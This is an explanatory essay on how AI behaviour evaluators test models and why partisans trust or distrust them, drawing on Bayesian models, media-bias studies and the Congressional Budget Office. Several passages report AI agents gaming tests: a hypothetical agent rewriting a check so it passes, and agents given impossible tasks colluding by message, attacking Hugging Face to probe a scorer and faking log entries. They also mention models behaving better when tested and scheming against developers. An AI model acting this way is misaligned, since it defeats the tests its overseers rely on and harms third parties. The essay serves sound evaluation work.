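# What makes an AI behaviour evaluator trusted across partisan divides

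## What does an AI behaviour evaluator do, and why do its politics matter?

An AI behaviour evaluator is a body that tests what an AI model tends to do and reports the results to people outside the company that built the model. It might look for deception, flattery, rule-breaking, or a political lean. Capability testing, by contrast, measures what a model is able to do at all. A model may be able to write a convincing lie but almost never do so unprompted, and a behaviour evaluator tries to measure how often it does.

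By late 2026 such numbers influenced decisions about releasing models and debates over AI laws. Evaluators had drifted into the role of a referee institution, such as a budget office or an election authority, whose job is to produce findings that opposing political sides will accept. The dispute over who should do this job for AI has been mostly American so far, and most of the evidence about what makes a referee believable also comes from the United States.

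### One test, from prompt to published finding

A hypothetical but typical evaluation might test whether a coding agent (a model that can run commands and edit files on its own) is honest when it cannot finish a job. The evaluator's staff write a task in which the agent's program must pass an automatic check, but a bug in the check makes every honest solution fail. They leave the file containing the check where the agent can edit it. They prompt the agent to get the check to pass and then describe what it did. Because the same model can behave differently on each attempt, they run the task 500 times and save a transcript of every run.

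Reading 500 long transcripts by hand is slow, so a second model does the first pass, grading each one against a rubric, a written list of what earns which mark. The British government's AI Security Institute uses the same method, mostly for capability tests. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how subject experts write the rubrics, a language model applies them, and scores from human experts calibrate the automatic grader. Suppose the grader marks 60 of the 500 runs as cheating because the agent rewrote the check. Human readers review a sample and agree. The evaluator then reports that the model cheated in 12% of runs.

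People made at least four choices to produce that measurement, and another team could have made each one differently.

Someone has to choose which AI behaviours are worth testing. The AI Security Institute chooses its areas by looking for the critical risks with the most potential for harm, which is sensible but leaves open whose idea of harm counts. A parent worried about chatbots and teenagers, or a senator worried about censorship, would have spent the money on something else.

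Evaluators also decide how to grade behaviour. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had to sort tens of thousands of messages that AI agents had sent one another during a hacking incident. Their automatic classifier could not reliably separate attempts to trick a scoring program from attempts to tamper with logs, so they merged the two categories. Merging them openly was good practice, but it still changed what readers see on the chart.

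The definition of failure probably matters most. Suppose that in 40 of the 60 bad runs, the agent edited the check and said so in its closing message. From the same transcripts, a tester who counts every edited check as cheating would report a 12% cheating rate, while one who counts only concealed edits would report 4%.

An evaluator also chooses how to word its results. "Cheated in 12% of runs" and "behaved honestly in 88% of runs, on a task built to be impossible" can both accurately describe the same result. Wijk and colleagues faced this choice when they reported that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained entries that agents had managed to fake. They added in the same sentence that all the faking they saw was small in scale. A newspaper that left out this qualification would have given its readers a rather different impression.

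Evaluators can limit some of this discretion in advance. The AI Security Institute compares each model with humans or other models to give its scores a baseline, and it aims to define beforehand which results would cross a threshold of concern. Some discretion always remains, but hardly anybody minds when the test is about buggy software. When the questions are about gun control instead, a Republican or a Democrat can suspect bias in each of the four choices, sometimes correctly.

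The tests also have technical limits that sceptics of any party can point to. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that this leaves evaluators guessing how it would act in real use. Outside testers have also usually seen only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that serious trouble can start much earlier, while a company is using a model internally, and that part of the risk lies in the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs. Testing the final version catches neither problem, so the paper calls for embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with continuing access inside an AI company, similar to an employee's.

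Before 2025, the British institute thought the science was too young for anyone to certify a system as safe. Huo (2026) reported for NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that many questions about the science and the field's independence still remained in the autumn of 2026.

### Who does the testing

AI developers are best placed to examine their own models. They test each model and describe the results in a system card, which they publish when they release it. They also have the most to lose from a bad result, which is a good reason to involve outsiders. OpenAI says its outside partners run independent evaluations, review the company's methods, or probe a model directly as subject-matter experts.

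Independent research groups, several of them nonprofits, do much of the outside evaluation of AI behaviour. The most prominent is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. METR is funded mainly by donations and reports that it has taken no funding from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it examine the most capable models they had in-house at the time. Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as AI models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. Transluce, a nonprofit lab, is another such group.

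Besides the British institute, governments' testing bodies include CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. NIST (2026), the federal standards agency, announced new CAISI agreements with developers in May. Developers often hand over models with the safeguards reduced or removed, and officials can test them in classified settings. CAISI's testing focuses on national security, and it is an open question whether such a centre can stay independent of the party in power.

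Commercial firms make up the rest. The contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that many evaluations look only at performance and skip matters such as how much a model's responses vary. The consultancy Accenture is one of Anthropic's evaluators. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, is embedding researchers at OpenAI, chiefly to inform OpenAI's staff. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that this arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

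These categories overlap. METR's donors include the British institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

### Trust, trustworthiness and the gap between parties

An evaluator is trustworthy if it is accurate and impartial, and trusted if people believe that it is. Half the country can distrust a careful evaluator, and people can trust an inaccurate one for years before anybody checks its work.

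A private evaluator needs to be trusted as well as trustworthy, because it cannot stop a release or pass a law, and its findings matter only when somebody else acts on them. In a country where control of government changes hands every few years, a safety rule based on findings that only one party believes may not outlast that party's majority. But an evaluator that set out to be liked could start publishing one finding that embarrasses the left for every one that embarrasses the right, whatever the tests showed, which would make its findings less accurate and less worthy of trust.

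An evaluator has cross-partisan credibility when supporters of opposed parties accept its findings at similar rates, including findings that hurt their own side. A small partisan trust gap, the difference between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who trust the evaluator, doesn't guarantee this. Suppose 62% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans trust Evaluator A, a gap of 24 percentage points, while 51% and 49% trust Evaluator B, a gap of only 2 points. Suppose also that 70% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats accept B's finding that a popular model leans left, and that the shares swap when B reports that a rival model leans right. B then lacks cross-partisan credibility, and its trust gap is small only because these opposite differences average out.

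The overall level of trust matters as well as the gap between parties. If only 15% of each party trusts an evaluator, there is no gap, but the evaluator is still useless as a referee.

### How the question became pressing in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test at the time. Wijk and two colleagues spent six days at OpenAI investigating, without payment. Two of the three were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They found that many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. These agents looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave one another messages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's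 automatic scorer worked.

Their account appeared on August 26. On September 12, Amodei, the chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, built a policy proposal partly on the incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that AI companies must slow the growth of their models' capabilities, and that as a first step each should admit a team of embedded evaluators from a group such as METR. He immediately committed Anthropic to admitting such a team and compared the arrangement to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The timing was awkward for the whole industry. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher had just resigned in public, accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Researchers had also uncovered an earlier episode that OpenAI had kept quiet, in which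 agents took over a German programming wiki and made more than 15,000 edits.

Sam Altman of OpenAI made a matching pledge the same day. Within a week, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had also called for embedding outsiders, and more than 100 people had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on how to do it credibly. The signatories are a mixed group that includes Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton; Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan; Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League; and Vinh Nguyen, formerly chief AI officer of the National Security Agency. Nearly everything they ask for concerns independence from AI companies. The closest they come to party politics is a request that companies draw on "differing viewpoints and areas of expertise".

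The choice of evaluator became a political dispute. Some White House officials and AI executives told Curi that the existing groups are too close to the leading AI companies, and critics singled out people at METR for ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much work on AI risk. The White House preferred to let the industry police itself. "These people are not 12-year-olds," one official said of the companies. Within days, Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, and a former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack as an evaluator.

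Critics of corporate power also distrust evaluators that are close to the AI companies, but they propose public rules where the other camp proposes self-policing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the commercial race, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' openness was welcome but rested only on their goodwill. An evaluator that cut every tie to industry would address the complaint both camps share, but it would not settle their disagreement about regulation.

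On September 29 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control: checks on models during training and deployment, an internal team that verifies those checks, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board to oversee the rest. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the work as finished. Basu also described Amodei as a bogeyman to Trump's movement. This handicaps METR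 in particular, because Amodei had named it as the model of an embedded evaluator.

Each company then chose its own evaluators. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team had begun work with employee-like access by October 15. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz thought all four were good picks but that the access fell short of what Altman had promised.

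All this shows what officials, executives and experts think, and is weak evidence about voters. Testing whether ordinary Republicans and Democrats would believe METR or CAISI would require naming the evaluator to them, showing them a finding that embarrasses their own side, and comparing how many in each party accept it. Partisans have had far longer to form a view of the Congressional Budget Office, fact-checkers and election officials, so much of the case for any particular design of AI evaluator has to rest on analogy with those bodies. The analogy is imperfect because people can eventually compare a budget forecast with the actual budget, and a losing candidate can often ask for a recount, but very few people can repeat a test on an unreleased model inside a private company.

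## How do people decide whether a judge of disputed facts is fair?

People who cannot check a judge's findings can still look at which side has won so far. If one party keeps winning, the judge may be biased, or that party may keep being right. Which explanation seems more likely to people depends on what they already thought of the parties. So even when the judge is honest and everyone reasons well, supporters of one party can trust the judge more than supporters of the other do.

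### A judge who might be biased

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. The new odds that the belief is true equal the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probability if the belief is true to its probability if the belief is false.

Suppose a judge settles factual disputes between two parties, Blue and Red. An honest judge gets the answer right 90% of the time. A biased judge always rules for Blue. Two readers follow the rulings, and both start 90% sure that the judge is honest (odds of 9 to 1). They differ only in their politics. The Blue reader thinks Blue has an 80% chance of being right in any given dispute, and the Red reader thinks it has a 20% chance.

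The Blue reader expects an honest judge to rule for Blue correctly with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and by mistake with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, for a total of 0.74. The Red reader's total is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. A biased judge always rules for Blue, so each ruling for Blue multiplies the Blue reader's odds that the judge is honest by 0.74 and the Red reader's by 0.26.

After three rulings for Blue, the Blue reader's odds that the judge is honest are 9 × 0.74³, or about 3.6 to 1, which is a probability of 78%. The Red reader's odds are 9 × 0.26³, or about 0.16 to 1, which is 14%. Then the judge rules for Red. A biased judge never does that, so both readers become certain that the judge is honest.

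This recovery is unrealistic, because a biased judge would occasionally rule for the other side, if only to appear fair. Suppose the biased judge rules for Red 10% of the time. A ruling for Blue then multiplies the two readers' odds by 0.74 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.82 and 0.26 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.29, and a ruling for Red multiplies them by 0.26 ÷ 0.1 = 2.6 and 0.74 ÷ 0.1 = 7.4.

| Belief that the judge is honest | Blue reader, if a biased judge never rules for Red | Red reader, if a biased judge never rules for Red | Blue reader, if a biased judge rules for Red 10% of the time | Red reader, if a biased judge rules for Red 10% of the time |
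|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| After one ruling for Blue | 87% | 70% | 88% | 72% |
| After two | 83% | 38% | 86% | 43% |
| After three | 78% | 14% | 83% | 18% |
| After a fourth ruling, for Red | 100% | 100% | 93% | 62% |

The ruling for Red still has a large effect on the Red reader, but it no longer brings that reader back to 90%. The more often a biased judge rules for Red, the weaker such a ruling is as evidence of honesty. If a biased judge ruled for Red 26% of the time, the Blue reader could not tell that judge from an honest one, because the Blue reader expects an honest judge to rule for Red that often.

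If Blue is in fact right in 80% of disputes, an honest judge will rule for Blue in about 37 cases out of 50. After those 50 rulings, the Blue reader is 99.9% sure that the judge is honest, while the Red reader puts the chance at less than one in a million. More honest rulings widen the gap. Under these assumptions, the Red reader eventually stops trusting any judge who rules for Blue more than about 62% of the time, so this judge could keep the Red reader's trust only by getting more answers wrong.

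Much of this result depends on the assumption that the readers never change their minds about how often Blue is right. A real Red reader might learn from the early rulings that Blue has a better case than expected. But that would require trusting the judge, and the Red reader's trust drops by about 20 points after a single ruling.

### Using one's own judgement as a yardstick

*Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) models people who learn about the facts and their sources at the same time. Each person faces a long series of political questions and never learns the true answers. On each question, they have a source's report and their own reasoning, which might be based on a hunch or something they saw at their polling place. The more the source agrees with their reasoning, the more they trust the source. Their reasoning has a slight political bias,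 but they assume it has none.

In the simplest version of the model, a person's trust in a source settles at

trust = A + (b × B) ÷ a

A is the source's accuracy, the correlation between its reports and the truth. B is its slant, the correlation between its errors and the conservative position. Lowercase a and b are the accuracy and slant of the person's own reasoning.

A conservative whose reasoning is weak (a = 0.2) and tilted slightly to the right (b = 0.1) would give a neutral source with an accuracy of 0.7 a trust of 0.7, which is correct. But they would give a right-slanted source with an accuracy of only 0.5 and a slant of 0.5 a trust of 0.5 + (0.1 × 0.5) ÷ 0.2 = 0.75, and so prefer the worse source. A liberal with the opposite tilt would give that same source 0.25. If the conservative's own reasoning had an accuracy of 0.5, they would give the slanted source only 0.6 and prefer the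 neutral one.

A small bias does the most damage where people are poor judges of the subject. AI evaluation looks especially vulnerable, because hardly any voters can tell from experience whether an unreleased model deceives its users.

Two further results are discouraging for neutral bodies. When people know which answer is the conservative one, biased readers on both sides come to see an unbiased source as biased against them. Following a more diverse set of sources doesn't reliably help either, and can increase disagreement. The assumption most open to challenge is that people trust their own reasoning completely. Gentzkow and colleagues reply that someone with no trusted starting point could never learn whom to trust, and that their main results still hold if people admit to a small bias. The work is theoretical and doesn't measure how biased real voters are.

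### Rulings against presumed sympathies

In the judge example, a ruling for Red matters so much because a biased judge would seldom make it. The ruling is also strong evidence about the dispute itself. In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert published a model of political advice in which a rational person may prefer a biased adviser to a neutral one, even if the biased advice is no cheaper. *The Persuasion Effects of Political Endorsements* (Boudreau 2016) explains that this is because advice is worth paying for only if it might change a decision, and an adviser who recommends the option they were expected to dislike is more likely to change one.

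Suppose a reader is 95% sure that Blue is right. If a neutral adviser who is right 90% of the time sides with Red, the reader's belief in Blue falls to 68%, so the reader still favours Blue. Now suppose the adviser is known to lean towards Blue, and sides with Red in only half of the cases where Red is right and in 1% of the cases where Blue is right. If this adviser sides with Red, the reader's belief in Blue falls from 95% to 28%. If the same adviser had sided with Blue, it would have risen only to 97%.

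Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, found that newspaper endorsements persuaded more American voters when the paper's choice was surprising. They combined endorsements in the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections with daily polling of about 32,000 people, and used each paper's readership and ownership to estimate how likely it was to back the Democrat. The estimate was 90% for the New York Times and 17% for the Dallas Morning News. When the Times endorsed Gore and the Morning News endorsed Bush, as expected, each persuaded less than 1% of its readers to switch. Surprising endorsements from the Denver Post and the Chicago Sun-Times persuaded about 3%. The effect is modest, and it became statistically weaker when they allowed each paper's readers to follow their own trend over the campaign. An endorsement is also a recommendation, which people may treat differently from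 a finding of fact.

People judge a body's findings by the sympathies they presume it has, whether or not it has them. METR's critics place it close to Anthropic and to effective altruism, so a METR report that embarrassed Anthropic should impress those critics more than one that embarrassed xAI. Reports that please the side a body is presumed to favour can be accurate and still persuade hardly anyone on the other side, and they may even backfire. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) describes conditions in which a rational voter who hears bad news about a candidate from a possibly biased source ends up liking the candidate more.

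If a known bias can be useful, appointing two evaluators with opposite leanings might help. Krishna and Morgan (1999) found that a decision maker with two expert advisers always benefits from consulting both rather than one if their biases are opposed, unless both are extremists, and never benefits if their biases are alike. This is more hopeful than Gentzkow and colleagues' result on diverse sources. The difference is that Krishna and Morgan's advisers are perfectly informed and serve a single decision maker, whereas the voters in Gentzkow and colleagues' model have to work out which sources are accurate and which are slanted, using a standard that is itself biased.

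People can also believe a body they think is against them. Boudreau describes a model by the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins in which an adviser's interests conflict with the listener's. If lies are likely enough to be discovered and the penalty is large enough, the adviser tells the truth anyway, and the listener can rely on the advice.

### When both sides see the same coverage as hostile

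The readers described so far counted the rulings correctly, but *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) reports evidence that committed partisans may not. In the study, 144 Stanford students watched the same 36 minutes of American network news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut, and about Israel's responsibility for it. Of the students, 68 called themselves pro-Israeli, 27 pro-Arab, and 49 mixed or neutral. They rated the programmes from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 as fair. Pro-Israeli students gave an average of 2.9 and pro-Arab students 6.7, so each group thought the coverage favoured the other side.

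Part of the disagreement was about what counted as fair coverage. People who think the facts overwhelmingly support their side will regard an even-handed programme as distorted. But the groups also disagreed about what the programmes had shown. Pro-Arab students recalled 42% of the references to Israel as favourable and 26% as unfavourable, while pro-Israeli students recalled 16% as favourable and 57% as unfavourable. Each group also expected the programmes to turn neutral viewers against its own side. A large gap in perceived bias remained after Vallone and colleagues adjusted for the differences in perceived content, so different standards of fairness and different perceptions of the content both seem to have contributed.

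Bayes' rule can reproduce the first mechanism. The two readers in the earlier example might instead suspect a subtler bias, in which the judge rules for the other side 60% of the time whatever the facts. The judge then issues 20 rulings, ten for each party. Each reader expected an honest judge to favour their own party 74% of the time, so an even split fits the subtle bias better than honesty, and both readers' belief that the judge is honest falls from 90% to about 50%. The second mechanism is harder to reconcile with the model because it changes the evidence before anyone reasons about it.

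Within both partisan groups, the students who rated themselves better informed saw more bias against their side. This suggests that publishing more detail may not win over an evaluator's critics, though the students' self-ratings may not reflect how much they actually knew.

The hostile media effect has limits. Vallone and colleagues first looked for it by showing Carter and Reagan supporters articles about the 1980 presidential race after the election, when few of them still cared, and found nothing. In a telephone survey of 160 voters just before that election, 66% said the media were generally fair. Of those who saw partiality, 89% thought it went against their own candidate. Scores of later experiments and surveys have found hostile media effects on other subjects, but Vallone and colleagues only suggested that referees and arbitrators would face the same accusations. For AI evaluation,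 this probably means that the effect will be weak while most voters don't care much about a finding, and stronger once a model or a company becomes a party symbol.

### Losing after a fair hearing

Research on procedural justice focuses on how a judge reaches a verdict more than on the verdict itself. The psychologist Tom Tyler, its best-known proponent, argues that people accept even unwelcome decisions more readily if the authority treated them fairly. Fair treatment usually includes voice (a chance to put one's case beforehand), consistency and respect. Tyler and Allan Lind argue that it matters largely because people take it as a sign that the authority, and the group it represents, value them.

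This is attractive for a referee institution, since somebody loses every time it publishes. But in a partisan dispute, the authority often seems to belong to the other side. *Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions* (Ståhl, Vermunt and Ellemers, 2008) reports an experiment on this situation, in which 128 Swedish university students imagined that a manager from a rival department was choosing between them and one of the manager's own staff for a desirable post. The experiment varied whether the manager had a reputation for favouring the home department, whether the candidates could argue their case, and who got the post. Being able to argue their case made students more willing to accept the decision only if the manager was reputed to be unbiased. There was some evidence that the outcome mattered more when the manager was reputed to be biased.

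So a hearing seems to make a judge look fair mainly when the judge already has a good reputation. An evaluator that invites conservative critics to comment on its test designs may get little credit from them if they already assume it will ignore what they say.

Other evidence suggests that procedure matters less than Tyler hoped, even in ordinary politics. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) reports 28 experiments in Sweden. In some of them, school classes received money, about $290 on average, to either give to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. The researchers varied how the class reached its decision and then asked the pupils whether they accepted it. Getting the preferred outcome affected acceptance far more than the procedure did. Losing can also make a procedure seem less fair, so a process that is fair on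 paper may not feel fair to those who most need persuading. These were decisions about what to do, though, and people may be more willing to give way on a question of fact.

### Would it help to alternate verdicts?

The three accounts differ most clearly in what they predict when a body rules against its presumed friends. In the Bayesian model, both readers should trust it more, including the one whose side has just lost (83% to 93% in the table). If the hostile media effect dominates, the losing side will complain and committed people on the winning side will treat the ruling as overdue. In Tyler's theory, the response depends mainly on whether the losers felt heard. An experiment could test these predictions by varying which side an evaluator's finding embarrassed and whether that side had a chance to respond first.

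They also bear on the shortcut of matching every finding against the left with one against the right. Alternation would quickly dispel the suspicion that a body never rules for Red, but readers can learn to suspect alternation too. Suppose the Blue and Red readers both start 90% sure that the judge is honest and 10% sure that it alternates, with either party equally likely to go first. Six perfectly alternating rulings would lower their belief in the judge's honesty to 11%. The partisan trust gap would be zero because both readers would disbelieve the judge equally.

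People would be right not to trust a judge who alternates between the two sides whatever the facts, because such a judge is correct half the time, no better than guessing. In the simplest version of the model by Gentzkow and colleagues, trust in an unslanted source eventually matches its true accuracy, so people on both sides would learn to ignore this judge.

Alternating rulings between the sides does no better, according to the psychological accounts. Committed partisans would still notice the rulings they lost. Taking turns is also unfair because it doesn't decide cases on their merits, so if people found out, the body would lose the reputation that makes a fair hearing matter. Alternation might still please the many people who don't feel strongly and only glance at how many rulings each side has won, which is presumably why anyone would try it.

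A safer option is to balance the questions without adjusting the answers to make them look balanced. An evaluator could test for both the censorship that worries the right and the corporate abuses that worry the left, and commit in advance to publishing whatever it finds. It would then have regular chances to rule against its presumed sympathies, and such rulings would be some evidence that it is fair. The results might still favour one side, and they should if the other side is wrong more often.

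## How has the Congressional Budget Office kept both parties using its numbers?

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has a staff of about 270 and works for the US Congress. By law, it must estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a committee approves, whichever party wrote it, so it regularly has chances to disappoint both parties. Republicans and Democrats have both attacked its estimates for fifty years, and both still quote them. Most of the evidence about CBO concerns whether politicians use its numbers, which they can do without believing them.

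### How a bill gets its price

Every estimate for a bill starts from the baseline, a ten-year projection of federal revenue and spending that assumes current law will mostly stay the same. Analysts then work out what the bill would change, including how people and companies would respond. The difference from the baseline is the bill's cost, known in Washington as its score.

A provision of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law that Republicans passed in July 2025, stops several groups of immigrants from receiving tax credits for health insurance. CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) describes how the office estimated the provision's effects. Its analysts counted the people affected using records from the immigration service and the State Department, then adjusted the count for CBO's population forecast and for court rulings and official decisions up to April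 10, 2025. They removed people who would not have qualified anyway and estimated how many of the rest would have enrolled, on the view that recent immigrants claim federal benefits less often than similar people born in the United States. They estimated that about 800,000 fewer immigrants would be enrolled in an average year, saving about $70 billion over the decade. The estimated saving would have been larger if they had assumed that immigrants enrol as readily as everyone else.

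CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Public Law 119-21* (2025) notes that the law assigns the official estimates of tax changes to the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation, another congressional body, and that CBO adds their figures to its own. So some of the anger at CBO over tax cuts is about numbers that another office produced.

### What protects the office

Congress created CBO in 1974, during a fight with President Nixon over his refusal to spend money that Congress had approved. Until then, Congress had relied on the White House budget office for its figures. *What is the CBO?* (Freking, 2025) explains that lawmakers wanted an alternative to an office controlled by whichever party holds the presidency. Both parties therefore had a reason to want CBO that was unrelated to beating each other. That reason still matters on the right. *Further opportunities for the Congressional Budget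 Office to support Congress* (Couchman, 2025), by a fellow at the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, credits CBO with making Congress much less dependent on the executive branch.

The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, a senior member of the majority, appoint the director for four years after hearing from the two budget committees. Either chamber can vote to dismiss the director. The president has no say in this, and the minority party has no formal say either. When one party controls both chambers, its leaders can choose the director alone, constrained only by the legal requirement to ignore party affiliation.

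Alice Rivlin, the economist who ran the office from 1975 to 1983, settled much of what the law left open. The 1974 act did not say whether CBO should give advice as well as figures, and Rivlin decided that it would never recommend a policy. That makes its work easier to accept, since a member can agree with CBO's estimate of what a bill would cost and still support the bill. In Sprunt's *What in the world is the CBO?*, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a later director, compared this to a shopper who accepts the price and still wants to buy. When CBO publishes options for cutting the deficit, it includes arguments for and against each one.

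Under Rivlin, the office also contradicted presidents of both parties early on. In 1977 it found that President Carter's energy plan would save less oil than he claimed, which annoyed the Democrats who then ran Congress. In 1981 it projected larger deficits from President Reagan's first budget than Reagan did. Rivlin was a Democrat, so the finding against Carter should impress a sceptical Republican most.

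CBO treats the two parties more equally when it releases finished estimates than when it helps with drafts. It sends a finished estimate to the bill's sponsor and to the chair and ranking member (the senior member from the minority) of each committee concerned, and posts it online at about the same time, according to *How CBO Supported Congress During the 2025 Budget Reconciliation Process* (Swagel, 2025). Its help with unpublished drafts is confidential. The law gives priority to the budget committees, followed by the spending and tax committees, and individual members get whatever time is left. The majority probably benefits more from this arrangement because it runs the committees. Glenn Grothman, a Wisconsin Republican, complained that members may have to amend a bill in committee without seeing its cost. CBO replied that early figures are often piecemeal and soon out of date, and that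 it would need more staff to make them fit to publish.

The office also publishes a good deal about its methods. In 2025 it released 51 data files, and outsiders can download the code behind some of its models and reproduce the results. CBO (2026) described how it estimated the effects of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act on the economy. But many models contain confidential tax or health records, and CBO says that anyone with certain models could work out the private data from its published projections. It gives ranges for its forecasts of growth and deficits, but seldom for the cost of a single bill, because calculating them would delay the estimate.

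### The fight over the One Big Beautiful Bill

The House passed its version of the bill in May 2025. In early June CBO estimated that it would add about $2.4 trillion to deficits over ten years and leave 10.9 million more people without health insurance in 2034. Republicans had complained about the national debt during the Biden years, and Democrats publicized the deficit estimate widely.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, wrote that CBO was notorious for getting things wrong, and on Fox News he called it "run by Democrats", as Morris (2025) reported. Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, said it was absurd to assume long-term growth of 1.8%. The Washington Times (2025) quoted her competing estimate that the bill would save $1.6 trillion. Independent forecasters were, if anything, more pessimistic than CBO. *How a 'Nonpartisan' Government Budget Office May Be Misleading Lawmakers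 on Spending* (O'Rourke, 2025) gave the critics most of the space but also reported an estimate of $3.3 trillion from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a university group.

CBO answered the complaint about growth on June 17 with a second estimate that included the bill's effects on the economy. The bill would raise output a little but also raise interest rates, making the government's existing debt more expensive. On balance, these effects raised the estimated cost to $2.8 trillion.

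The tax cuts from Trump's first term were due to expire at the end of 2025, so extending them counted as a cost. Senate Republicans avoided this by switching to a baseline that assumed the tax cuts would continue, under which extending them cost nothing. CBO published scores for the Senate bill under both baselines.

| What CBO estimated | Effect on deficits over ten years |
|---|---|
| House bill, June 2025, without interest | $2.4 trillion increase |
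| House bill, with interest on the extra debt | $3.0 trillion increase |
| Senate bill, usual baseline | $3.3 trillion increase |
| Senate bill, baseline that assumes the old tax cuts continue | $0.5 trillion decrease |
| Law as enacted, July 2025, without interest | $3.4 trillion increase |
| Law as enacted, February 2026 update, with interest and economic effects | $4.7 trillion increase |

American Action Forum's *CBO's Score of the House-Passed One Big Beautiful Bill Act* gives both House figures, and the last row comes from the ten-year outlook that CBO published in February 2026. In the same outlook, CBO credited Trump's higher tariffs with reducing deficits by $3.0 trillion, which is some evidence that it wasn't trying to hurt the administration. The Senate's manoeuvre is more worrying for anyone who wants to copy CBO, because the majority could change what CBO was measuring without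 having to discredit the office.

At a House Budget Committee oversight hearing on November 18, 2025, the chairman, Texas Republican Jodey Arrington, said that only CBO's accounts had been audited in fifty years and asked CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, to back an independent audit. "I support that," Swagel replied, according to the committee's *Top Moments* (2025). He added that the choice of auditors would matter, since some of CBO's work follows from the law and has no equivalent elsewhere. Arrington also had Swagel confirm a CBO finding that Arrington liked, that the new law would lower health insurance premiums.

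The committee had already called Swagel in to explain the office's deficit forecasts in January 2024. Those forecasts are the subject of *The Accuracy of CBO’s Recent Baseline Projections* (Swagel, 2024). The National Taxpayers Union's *25 Reforms for Enhancing Transparency and Accountability at the Congressional Budget Office* traces the call for an audit to a hearing that September.

### How accurate has it been?

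In April 2018 CBO projected $27 trillion in tax revenue for fiscal years 2018 to 2024, and the Treasury collected about $1.5 trillion more. Republicans cite this error more often than any other. Ron Estes, a Kansas Republican, told O'Rourke that CBO had therefore been wrong to say the 2017 tax cut would reduce revenue. But the extra revenue doesn't show that, because the Treasury might have collected even more without the cut, and nobody can observe how much it would have collected.

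Swagel attributed about $900 billion of the extra revenue to inflation after the pandemic, $700 billion to stronger economic activity and $250 billion to new tariffs, with other laws offsetting some of the gain. Part of the $700 billion may well have come from the tax cut. CBO's defenders have overstated their case too. Philip Joyce, a budget scholar at the University of Maryland, went further than Swagel and blamed the whole gap on inflation in an article that Econbrowser excerpted.

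An error of $1.5 trillion on $27 trillion is just under 6%, and errors of that size are normal. In its yearly review of its own forecasts, CBO (2026) found that forecasts made about a year ahead have been off by an average of 6% for revenue and 3% for spending since the 1980s. Its forecast for fiscal 2025 revenue was 6% too low. More than a third of that error came from tariffs that Trump imposed after the forecast, and CBO doesn't try to predict policies that no one has formally announced. CBO's study of its projections from 1984 to 2023 found that its near-term deficit errors were about as large as the White House's. This is a decent answer to people who would rather use White House numbers, though it doesn't show that CBO is more accurate.

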